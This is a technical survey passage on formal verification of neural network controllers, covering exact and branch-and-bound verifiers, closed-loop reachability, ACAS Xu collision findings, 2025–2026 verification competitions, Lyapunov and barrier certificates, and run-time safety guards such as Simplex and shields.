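Even the best linear bounds can be too loose to prove that a network meets its specification. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it meets a specification that allows outputs up to 0.6. But for x between −1 and 1, the best upper bound from linear relaxation is 0.75, so the proof fails.

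One way to get an exact answer is mixed-integer programming, which treats on and off as a variable. In the encoding that Tran and Xiang describe, a unit with input z and output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + Mδ, h ≤ M(1 − δ)

where M is a number larger than any value in the network and δ is either 0 or 1. If δ = 0, the conditions force h = z, so the unit is on. If δ = 1, they force h = 0. A standard solver then looks for an input, with a value of δ for every unit, that violates the specification. If it finds one, the network is at fault. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property.

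Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, a method for solving systems of linear constraints. It gives each unit separate variables for its input and output, and at first allows values that break the ReLU rule. It then repairs those values, and considers the on and off cases separately only for units where repairs keep failing. Many units never need this split, so it became practical to verify networks with hundreds of units.

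Exact methods are often too slow for larger networks, and the leading tools now use branch and bound. They first calculate a bound that is quick to compute for the whole box of inputs, and stop if it proves the property. Otherwise, they split the problem, either by cutting an input range in two or by fixing one unit as on in one part and off in the other, and repeat the process on each part. In the example with the peak, a single cut at x = 0.5 gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5 on both sides, which proves the specification.

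α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, works this way. It rewrites a property as a function F that must be positive throughout a box, then calculates a linear function that is never larger than F. The minimum of the linear function is easy to find because it always lies at a corner of the box. If that minimum is positive, the tool discards the box, so most of the computation goes to the few regions where F is close to zero. The tool can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

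### Closing the loop

Bounds on the commands become a statement about safety only when they are combined with the dynamics model. Suppose the cart from earlier is between 3 and 3.2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s. A verifier bounds the network's output over this box and finds that the braking command u lies between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s². To keep the numbers large enough to follow, let each command last half a second. The new distance and speed are

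d′ = d − 0.5v + 0.125u

v′ = v − 0.5u

The verifier takes the worst combination for each bound:

- smallest distance: 3 − 1.05 + 0.1 = 2.05 metres
- largest distance: 3.2 − 0.95 + 0.125 = 2.375 metres
- smallest speed: 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4 m/s
- largest speed: 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7 m/s

After half a second, the cart is in the box with d between 2.05 and 2.375 metres and v between 1.4 and 1.7 m/s. It can't have touched the wall in the meantime, because the distance only shrinks as the cart moves forwards, so it was never below 2.05 metres. The verifier then bounds the network's commands over the new box and repeats the step until the cart has stopped, the box touches the wall, or the time covered by the guarantee runs out.

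The box has grown from 20 to 32.5 centimetres in distance and from 0.2 to 0.3 m/s in speed. Some of this growth may not be real. Suppose that in this region the network computes u = v − 1.1, which gives exactly the commands from 0.8 to 1.0. Substituting this into the equation for speed gives v′ = 0.5v + 0.55, so the real speeds lie between 1.5 and 1.6 m/s. Their spread has halved to 0.1 m/s, but the calculation gives 0.3 because it pairs the fastest cart with the gentlest braking, although this network always brakes a faster cart harder.

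The next step starts from the inflated box and inflates it again. If the network applied the same rule for three steps, the calculated spread of speeds would be 0.675 m/s, 27 times the real spread of 0.025 m/s. Everett identifies this compounding as a fundamental difficulty of networks in feedback loops, since the outputs at one step affect the inputs at the next.

The solution is to preserve the connection between state and command for as long as possible. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that do this. CROWN-Reach inserts the two linear functions that CROWN produces into a polynomial approximation of the robot's motion, which preserves much of the cancellation in the cart example. CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, curved shapes that can also record how one variable depends on another. Most tools can also split the starting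 set into smaller boxes and follow each one separately. This works well for a cart with two state variables, but halving the range of each of a drone's twelve state variables would produce 4,096 boxes.

### ACAS Xu, from single outputs to collisions

Much of this research developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises them when to turn. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that the networks are about 1,000 times smaller than the table.

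The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, for a total of 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for doing nothing, turning left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and turning left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

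Katz and colleagues used Reluplex in 2017 to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network will advise a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers later checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each problem.

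Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a network, and none of them rules out a collision. Whether the aircraft collide depends on how the drone responds to the turn, what the network advises a second later, and so on for up to several minutes.

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the complete loop avoids collisions under assumptions that favoured the system. The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows all advice exactly and immediately. The unsafe set contains every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation.

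They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided the unsafe set into about 1.27 million pieces and calculated which states would lead into each piece one second later under a given turn. They kept only the states in which the networks would advise that turn, then repeated the calculation for the second before. If no earlier states were left, nothing could reach that piece of the unsafe set. If the earlier states went back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

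Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to the networks. This made the number of possible inputs finite, so they could check what the networks would advise by running them on every input, without analysing their ReLUs. The method works for a network of any size, provided it has few input variables.

Their program usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one, the network advises a slow drone to turn as soon as a fast aircraft comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the drone is moving away from the path of an aircraft behind it, and the network turns it back into that path. In a third, the angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds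 before the collision. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network's advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

These cases would have been hard to find by random testing. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one in 21 million did. No drone in those simulated collisions flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964. However, the simulated encounters were spread evenly over everything the system is supposed to handle, and real traffic is not. An earlier study with realistic encounters and sensor noise estimated the risk at about 1 in 10,000, but its results didn't show whether the noise or the networks were responsible. Bak and Tran's result shows that the networks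 can cause collisions by themselves.

The analysis did prove one version of the system safe. With the drone's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program examined 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no way to reach a collision. But those speeds are faster than an airliner's, the proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

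### Guarantees without a time limit

Most reachability tools analyze the closed loop only for a fixed length of time. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (NeurIPS 2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer object that a car's cruise control should be safe however long the trip is. Their method divides the proof into a part about the physics and a part about the network.

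The cart shows how this works. A command lasting T seconds is permitted if the cart can still stop afterwards:

d − vT + uT²/2 ≥ (v − uT)²/4

Full braking, u = 2, is always permitted if the cart could stop in time to begin with, because it shrinks both sides of d ≥ v²/4 by the same amount. So if the network outputs only permitted commands, a cart that starts with enough room will always have enough room. The states with d ≥ v²/4 then form an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves. The remaining step is to prove that the network's command is permitted at every state in that set. This proof concerns only the network, so it doesn't require propagating boxes through the loop, and no error accumulates.

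For real systems, Teuber and colleagues take the permitted commands from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control physical processes. The proof is checked by KeYmaera X, a successor to the tool that Quesel and colleagues used for the car and the stop sign. The condition that the network must then satisfy usually contains squares and products, as the cart's does, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace the curves with straight pieces, chosen so that the verifier may report false violations but won't miss real ones. They then run an ordinary verifier and check each violation it reports against the exact condition.

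They applied this to a different set of collision-avoidance networks, which advise pilots to climb or descend. Each has 270 ReLUs. For the case where the other aircraft flies level, they examined eight networks and proved two safe, in 17 and 21 minutes. The system uses these two when its previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other six are unsafe. Finding the first violation took between about 2 and 83 minutes, and listing all the unsafe regions took up to five and a half hours. In one case, the network tells the pilot to climb, then to descend, and six seconds later the aircraft are dangerously close.

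Bak and Tran analysed a version of the networks with rounded inputs, while Teuber and colleagues analysed the original networks. Their guarantee leaves out the advice "clear of conflict", however, and they found violations even for the two safe networks when they let the other aircraft climb or descend. The method also needs a set of permitted commands that someone has already proved safe. Researchers had published such a set for aircraft years earlier, but someone would have to work one out for a robot arm clearing a table before using the method.

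### What the tools could do in 2026

VNN-COMP, one of two annual competitions that show how far the methods have come, tests verifiers on networks alone. The 2026 edition listed 13 tools and had 24 sets of problems in its main track, up from 16 in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year.

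According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94 per cent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, settled 1,551. Branch and bound accounts for much of the gap between this entry and the top two.

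The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. That is 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the questions about it are much narrower, typically whether its answer stays the same when some pixels of a single photograph change slightly. Another set of problems covers movements of a robot's indoor camera as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition also includes vision transformers, the same family of networks as most vision-language-action models. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters so that the verifiers might be able to handle them.

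The competition also shows that a sound algorithm doesn't guarantee a sound program. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and another tool had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check. Proof-checking software addressed De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's criticism in the same way.

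ARCH-COMP tests verifiers on complete closed loops, and here the systems are much smaller. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems. Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The systems had between 2 and 12 state variables, and most guarantees covered between 1 and 20 seconds. These five problems show the range:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
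|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simplified car driving to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
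| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The difficulty of verifying the quadrotor depends heavily on the size of the starting set. CROWN-Reach proved the property only after splitting the set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full set, in which each position and velocity varies by up to 0.4 in either direction, but succeeded when they varied by up to 0.004. The spacecraft is hard to verify even though its dynamics are simple and simulations suggest that its controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear formula in the specification, a speed limit that changes with the distance to the other spacecraft.

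Frequent commands also make verification harder, because errors can build up at each step. In one benchmark, a cart balancing a pole receives a new command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. CORA found a proof only when each starting range was reduced to 40 per cent of its original size.

The tools disagreed about a single pendulum because they modeled the controller's timing differently, so both results can be right. Three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when it issues a command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the pendulum violates the specification.

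Progress from 2025 to 2026 was modest. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had run five tools on the same 12 problems. The four that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach was much faster and cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

The quadrotor's controller has roughly 9,000 parameters. A vision-language-action model with 3 billion is more than 300,000 times as large. The inputs also differ, since the quadrotor's network receives 12 exact numbers and a vision-language-action model receives camera images and a sentence. Nobody in either competition attempted anything close to a closed-loop proof for such a model.

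### A drone shaped like a seed

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) started from a design problem rather than a benchmark already put into a form that verification tools accept. They studied centimetre-scale drones modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, which glides long distances on the wind. Swarms of these drones could measure weather or pollution, but they could also collide, drift into restricted airspace or land in a fragile ecosystem.

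The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass. Kessler and colleagues simulated it with a conventional controller and trained a network to imitate the controller's commands, which came every half second. The network has six inputs, three hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 units, and one output, for a total of 77 parameters. Its 11 hidden units can be on or off in at most 2,048 combinations, so a computer could go through all of them.

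The physics was much harder. CORA could not run at first on the equations for air flowing around a tumbling plate, because their many nonlinear terms produced derivatives with more terms than its software supports. Kessler and colleagues simplified the equations by restricting the drone's pitch angle. Even then, the calculated reachable set grew exponentially after relatively few steps unless they divided the starting set into small pieces.

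The specification was also hard to verify. The drone should approach a sloping line through the air and then stay close to it for as long as it flies, with no time limit. CORA can handle the equations of motion, but only over a limited time, and Marabou, which verifies networks alone, can't handle equations of motion at all. Kessler and colleagues therefore had to replace the property they wanted with two weaker ones, one for each tool.

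They also trained some networks against worst-case changes to their inputs. This made the controllers more accurate and more robust, but it helped verification only a little because both tools were limited. A similar idea helped far more with the obstacle-avoiding robot in ARCH-COMP. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained the ordinary way, and just over 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

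## Training a controller together with its proof

The obstacle-avoiding robot's controller became about 200 times faster to verify when its designers trained it on whole sets of states. Other researchers go further and train the controller together with a certificate function that proves a property of it. A certificate reduces a claim about entire trajectories to an inequality about a single step, so the verifier doesn't have to follow boxes of states through time.

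### Why one step is enough

Let g(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the next state of the closed loop, and let x* be the target state. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues give three conditions for a Lyapunov function V on a set S that the loop never leaves:

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at every step, so after 50 steps at most 0.5 per cent of the starting value remains. V is zero only at the target, so the state has to approach the target. The argument works for any number of steps, and nobody has to calculate a trajectory.

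The proof must also show that the loop stays in S. S is usually the set of states in a box B where V is below a threshold ρ. Since V only falls, the state can't leave by crossing the threshold. It could still leave through a side of the box, so the verifier also checks that the next state is in B. S is then a proven part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the loop settles at the target. In continuous time, the third condition becomes dV/dt ≤ −κV, and the verifier has to bound the slope of V as well as its value.

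Stability alone doesn't rule out a collision on the way to the target, but if S doesn't overlap the unsafe set U, the same proof also shows that the robot is safe.

### A barrier for the cart

A barrier function proves safety without requiring the robot to settle anywhere. The cart's barrier B = v²/4 − d was positive in unsafe states. Li and colleagues use the opposite sign, so the barrier becomes h = d − v²/4 and safe states have h ≥ 0. Their condition is

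dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

where α is a positive number. The barrier may fall quickly while there is room to spare, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it gets there. If h starts at or above zero, it therefore never becomes negative.

The cart's distance d changes at rate −v and its speed v at rate −u, so v²/4 changes at rate −uv/2. Subtracting gives

dh/dt = −v + uv/2

Under full braking, u = 2 and the two terms cancel, so h keeps its starting value until the cart stops. Then v = 0 and h = d, so the cart is h metres from the wall. With weaker braking, h falls whenever the cart is moving, so full braking is the only safe command at h = 0.

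Further from the wall, the condition allows a range of braking commands, u ≥ 2 − 2αh/v. With α = 1 and a speed of 2 m/s, the cart may coast at 3 metres from the wall, must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 2 metres, and must brake fully at 1 metre. To prove a neural controller safe, a verifier checks that the network's command satisfies this inequality at every state with h ≥ 0.

It is easier to check whether any permitted command would satisfy the condition. If one always does, engineers call h a control barrier function and can build a safety filter around it. Li and colleagues point out that when dh/dt depends linearly on the command, checking the extreme commands is enough. For the cart, full braking always satisfies the condition.

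The distance d is a sensible measure of safety but not a barrier. The brakes act on the speed first, so d changes at rate −v whatever the command, and a cart still moving at d = 0 can't prevent d from falling. Whether a function is a barrier also depends on the model. On the tilted floor from earlier, full braking slows the cart at only 1.8 m/s², so dh/dt = −0.1v and h can drop below zero. Replacing v²/4 with v²/3.6 fixes this. School physics is enough to find that correction, but certificates for a drone or a robot arm are much harder to find by hand, so researchers train networks to represent them.

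### Learning from counterexamples

Much of this research builds on a method from 2019, which Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, describe as a loop between a learner and a falsifier:

1. Sample some states and add up how badly V violates the conditions at each one. The penalty is max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt), plus V² at the target.
2. Adjust the controller and V together to reduce the average penalty.
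3. Have a solver search the whole domain for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, stop.

A penalty of zero on the samples doesn't prove that the conditions hold at the states between them, so the proof comes entirely from the solver, dReal. Because dReal allows a small numerical error, it may return a state that only nearly violates the conditions. But it never misses a real violation, and a false alarm only adds another training example.

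Chang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems. For a balancing pendulum with two state variables, the conditions held at every state within a radius of 6 of the target, and the solver took 0.6 seconds. An older method based on polynomials certified an ellipse measuring 1.75 by 1.2. For a two-link balancing robot with four state variables, the radius was 0.5, and the solver took about 760 times as long. Chang and colleagues had to relax the conditions slightly for this robot and for a hovering fan with six state variables, because dReal ran into numerical problems.

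Near the target, V and its rate of change both approach zero, so numerical solvers can't reliably determine their signs. Chang and colleagues therefore excluded a tiny ball around the target from the check. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out that Chang and colleagues' learned controller doesn't give the command that would hold the system still at the target. The target is then not a resting point, so the claim that the system converges to it is unsound.

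*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to write certificates, which a solver or the proof checker Lean then checks. It describes the same fault in another published controller. Holding that system at its target takes a command of exactly 1, which the controller did not give. The original check had left out a disc of radius 0.1 around the target. Newer methods subtract the network's output at the target and add the command needed there, so the controller always gives the right command at the target.

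### Proofs for robots that can't see everything

Running an exact solver in every round is slow. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used mixed-integer programming to find violations, then either added them to the training data or adjusted the networks to reduce the worst one. Mixed-integer programming required approximating the robot's dynamics with linear pieces.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses an exact verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. During training, the method starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. This search takes little compute but can miss violations. The proof doesn't depend on the search, because α,β-CROWN checks the entire box.

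Yang and colleagues also dropped the unnecessary requirement that V fall everywhere in the box. Earlier methods imposed it even though they certified only the largest set of the form V < ρ that fit inside the box. Yang and colleagues require only that, for each state x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box.

In their example, a point in a square moves a tenth of the way to the centre at each step, and V is its squared distance from the centre. The point converges to the centre from anywhere in the square, but the earlier methods certify only the largest disc that fits inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball fills 8 per cent of the cube. When Yang and colleagues tried the old requirement on a drone with six state variables, their search always found violations.

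Most such proofs assume that the controller receives the exact state. Yang and colleagues also trained an observer, a network that estimates the state from sensor readings. The proof then has to cover the estimation errors as well as the true state, which doubles the number of variables. They took 94 seconds to verify a pendulum controller that measured only the angle and used a motor that could supply at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

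A harder case was a planar quadrotor, a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane. It had to hold a constant height using six lidar rays. The proof involved eight variables in total and took 8.9 hours. It accounts for a wrong initial estimate of the state but not for noise in the lidar, so the set W of disturbances in the general guarantee is empty.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

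Loose bounds are one reason why such proofs take hours. The previous section's example network had a true maximum of 0.5, but linear relaxation could only prove that its output stayed below 0.75. If the specification allows outputs up to 0.6, the network already satisfies it, so there are no counterexamples to train on. Certified training instead adjusts the weights to lower the bound. For example, multiplying the network's output by 0.8 lowers the bound to 0.6, and the proof succeeds without any splitting. Ordinary gradient descent can lower the bound because it is a differentiable function of the weights.

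*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to controllers and Lyapunov functions. Its training examples are small boxes of states instead of single states, because one bound over the whole region of states would be too loose to be useful. After each pass through the data, the method splits every box that the bounds can't yet verify, along whichever dimension reduces the loss most.

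For the planar quadrotor with a fully known state, training took 1.5 hours. The number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million, and by the end the bounds verified 95.6 per cent of them. Starting from these boxes, α,β-CROWN proved the rest in 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for Yang and colleagues' controller. For the lidar version, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports a smaller, fivefold speed-up for a planar quadrotor, so the benefit evidently depends on the set-up.

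The networks can also satisfy the conditions while leaving the certified region, where V < ρ, too small to be useful. This happens if V is large everywhere except at the target. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty when too few randomly chosen states fall inside the region.

VNN-COMP 2026 includes a problem set based on this method. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the verifiers would not have to handle sines and cosines. A successful proof therefore applies to this approximation, which adds another possible source of model mismatch.

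### Continuous time and moving targets

Shi and colleagues' proofs treat time as a series of steps. Li and colleagues (2025) worked in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound the product of V's slope and the robot's motion. They also tried to certify much larger regions. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so nearly all random samples would have missed it. They therefore drew some samples from inside the current estimate of the region and others from outside it, and enlarged the box to include the states that successful trajectories passed through. A second stage then removed counterexamples.

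The proof for the cart and pole took 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier ran for 58 hours and proved only that the drone never leaves a certain set of states. That could be enough for safety, but it doesn't show that the drone settles into a hover. For a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, there was no proof. More than a million simulated flights converged, but longer searches could still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

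These violations may come from a flaw in V rather than in the controller. After the first training stage alone, every sampled trajectory of the cart and pole converged, but none of the trained pairs of controller and V passed even the low-compute search for counterexamples. A low violation rate isn't a proof. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends its first stage when the rate drops below 1 per cent, a standard that a cart would meet even if it braked too late from one starting state in 200.

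Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, proved a different property, called contraction. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories move closer together, according to some measure of distance d:

d(x(t), x′(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) d(x(0), x′(0))

If x′ is a planned flight path, the drone converges to it, so one proof can cover many flights. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained the controller and the distance measure together for a quadrotor with ten state variables, using the verifier's bounds as the training loss. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The proof holds within a box 20 metres wide in each direction, for tilts of up to 22.5 degrees.

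The result holds only while the drone stays in the box, which the proof doesn't guarantee, and it sets no limits on the commands. In simulation, some flights left the box, although they came back. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe ways to guarantee that the drone stays inside, the simplest being to start it close enough to the planned path. With their numbers, a hovering drone could start no more than about 5.5 centimetres from its intended position. That calculation is cautious, so the true limit may be larger.

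None of these experiments reports a test on a real robot. The main results since 2024 are:

| Work | System | Variables | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, known state | 6 | Convergence, volume 3.29 | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | Convergence, volume 0.0000000067 | 8.9 hours |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, known state | 6 | Convergence, volume 54.39 | 49 seconds |
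| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | Convergence, volume 0.0000011 | 0.8 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole | 4 | Convergence, volume about 306 | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Planar quadrotor, known state | 6 | Staying in a set | 58 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Full quadrotor | 10 | Contraction while in a box | 644 seconds, with training |

### How large the certified regions are

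The volumes in the table are products of metres, radians and speeds, so they are only comparable for the same system. They also exaggerate progress. Shi and colleagues' region for the lidar quadrotor is 164 times larger than the previous one, which in eight dimensions is equivalent to making every side about 1.9 times longer.

The share of the box that a proof covers is more informative. In Shi and colleagues' results, it is 88 per cent for a two-variable pendulum with a strong motor, 8 per cent for the cart and pole, 1 per cent for the planar quadrotor, and 0.1 per cent for the lidar version. The lidar version's box allows height errors of only 10 centimetres either way, so a gust that pushed the drone 20 centimetres off its height would put it outside the guarantee.

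A robot that starts outside the certified region might still recover. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that levitates an iron ball with a magnet, a system with three state variables. The solver dReal confirmed the proof, and a numerical check found that the Lyapunov function V also decreases at many states outside the certified region.

The computation needed for certification grows quickly with the size of the region and the complexity of the robot. Branch and bound splits only the boxes that need it, but their number still rises steeply with the number of variables. α,β-CROWN examined 12 boxes to finish its proof for Shi and colleagues' pendulum with the strong motor, 154 million for the planar quadrotor, and 2.7 billion for the lidar version.

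Random disturbances make the problem even harder. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents certificates for noisy systems with three to five variables as an advance. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, not counting those of the object it is holding. Yang and colleagues name camera images as a goal for future work.

### When no certificate turns up

A search can fail because the controller is unsafe, because V is too simple or badly trained to prove a safe controller safe, or because the verifier runs out of time on a valid V. The last happened with Shi and colleagues' lidar quadrotor. α,β-CROWN had found no proof after 12 hours when it started from the whole box, but it verified the same controller and V in 0.8 hours when it started from the boxes used in training.

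An apparent success can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier proof for a simplified aircraft with six state variables had skipped parts of the box. Once they corrected the code, the earlier training method no longer worked for that aircraft.

### Contact with objects

None of the robots in these experiments picks up or bumps into anything, because most of the methods need smooth motion. Chang and colleagues work with rates of change, Harapanahalli and colleagues require dynamics with continuous derivatives, and Yang and colleagues assume that a small change in the current state causes only a small change in the next one.

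Contact can violate all of these assumptions. When a robot's foot hits the floor, its downward speed drops to zero almost instantly. A gripper that closes a millimetre too high may miss a cup's handle, while one at the right height lifts the cup. If a box of states contains both gripper positions, then however many times the verifier splits it, one of the smaller boxes still contains both outcomes, so the bounds there never become tight.

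Engineers can instead write separate equations for each combination of contacts and require that V not increase when the robot switches between them. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional possible point of contact. A hand with ten such points has 1,024 combinations, and the proof has to cover each one and every possible switch between them.

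## Guarding an unproved controller while it runs

The proofs described so far cannot handle a hand with ten possible points of contact or a network with billions of parameters. For such robots, engineers can use run-time enforcement, in which they leave the network unproved and verify only a small guard between the network and the motors.

### A switch and a backup controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simple backup controller can keep it safe, and a monitor decides which of them drives the motors. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated normal flight controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

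For the cart, the backup controller is full braking, and the monitor checks that d ≥ v²/4 will still hold when the next command is due. Suppose each command lasts a tenth of a second and the network lets the cart coast at 2 m/s. The monitor allows this until the cart is 1.2 metres from the wall, because one more step of coasting leaves exactly the 1 metre it needs to stop. If the cart is any closer, the monitor switches to full braking.

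As shown earlier, full braking keeps d ≥ v²/4 true. The monitor blocks any command that would make it false, so the cart stays safe whatever the network commands.

Relying on a backup controller only works if the backup is simple enough to prove. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHIELD* that some legged robots use a learned backup controller, which is as unpredictable as the main one in situations its training did not cover.

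### Shields built from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order of events rather than distances and speeds. Temporal logic expresses such rules by adding operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Manganaris and colleagues use the example of a robot that moves between two offices, a conference room, a storage room and a break room. One of its rules is

□(C_busy ⇒ ¬C)

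which means that it is always true that if the conference room is busy, the robot is not in it.

A shield is a guard that software constructs from such a rule. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. The construction treats the robot's situation as a game against its surroundings:

1. List the possible states and actions, including everything that people nearby might do.
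2. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
3. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
4. At run time, block any action that could lead to a marked state and substitute one that can't.

The shield can be stricter than the rule appears. If people can walk into the conference room at any moment, a robot already inside may break the rule before it can leave, so the shield has to keep the robot out even when the room is empty. To let the robot in, the designers would have to assume some warning, such as a room calendar that shows each meeting early enough for the robot to get out.

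The robot in the example also has to visit the break room eventually. An ordinary shield can't enforce this, because the robot could always go later, so no single action breaks the requirement. Shields also need a finite list of states, and dividing each of a drone's twelve state variables into just ten values gives a trillion combinations.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies the same backward reasoning to continuous motion. It gives each state a number V, the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a master's thesis, gives the equation for a system that moves in steps:

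V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(f(s, a)) }

Here l(s) is the safety margin in the current state s, f(s, a) is the next state after action a, and the maximum is over all actions. A computer starts with V = l at every point of a grid and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

For the cart, l is the distance to the wall. At 0.9 metres and 2 m/s, the current margin l is 0.9, but V is −0.1 because the cart would travel 10 centimetres too far even under full braking. In general, V = d − v²/4, which is the barrier function from the previous section. If the floor can tilt, the calculation assumes the worst tilt at each step and gives V = d − v²/3.6, so nobody has to correct the formula by hand.

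V provides both the monitor and the backup controller. The network stays in control while V is well above zero, and when V gets close to zero, the guard applies the action that keeps V highest. The grid can become too large to compute as the number of variables grows. With 100 values per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points for its two variables, and a planar quadrotor needs a trillion for its six.

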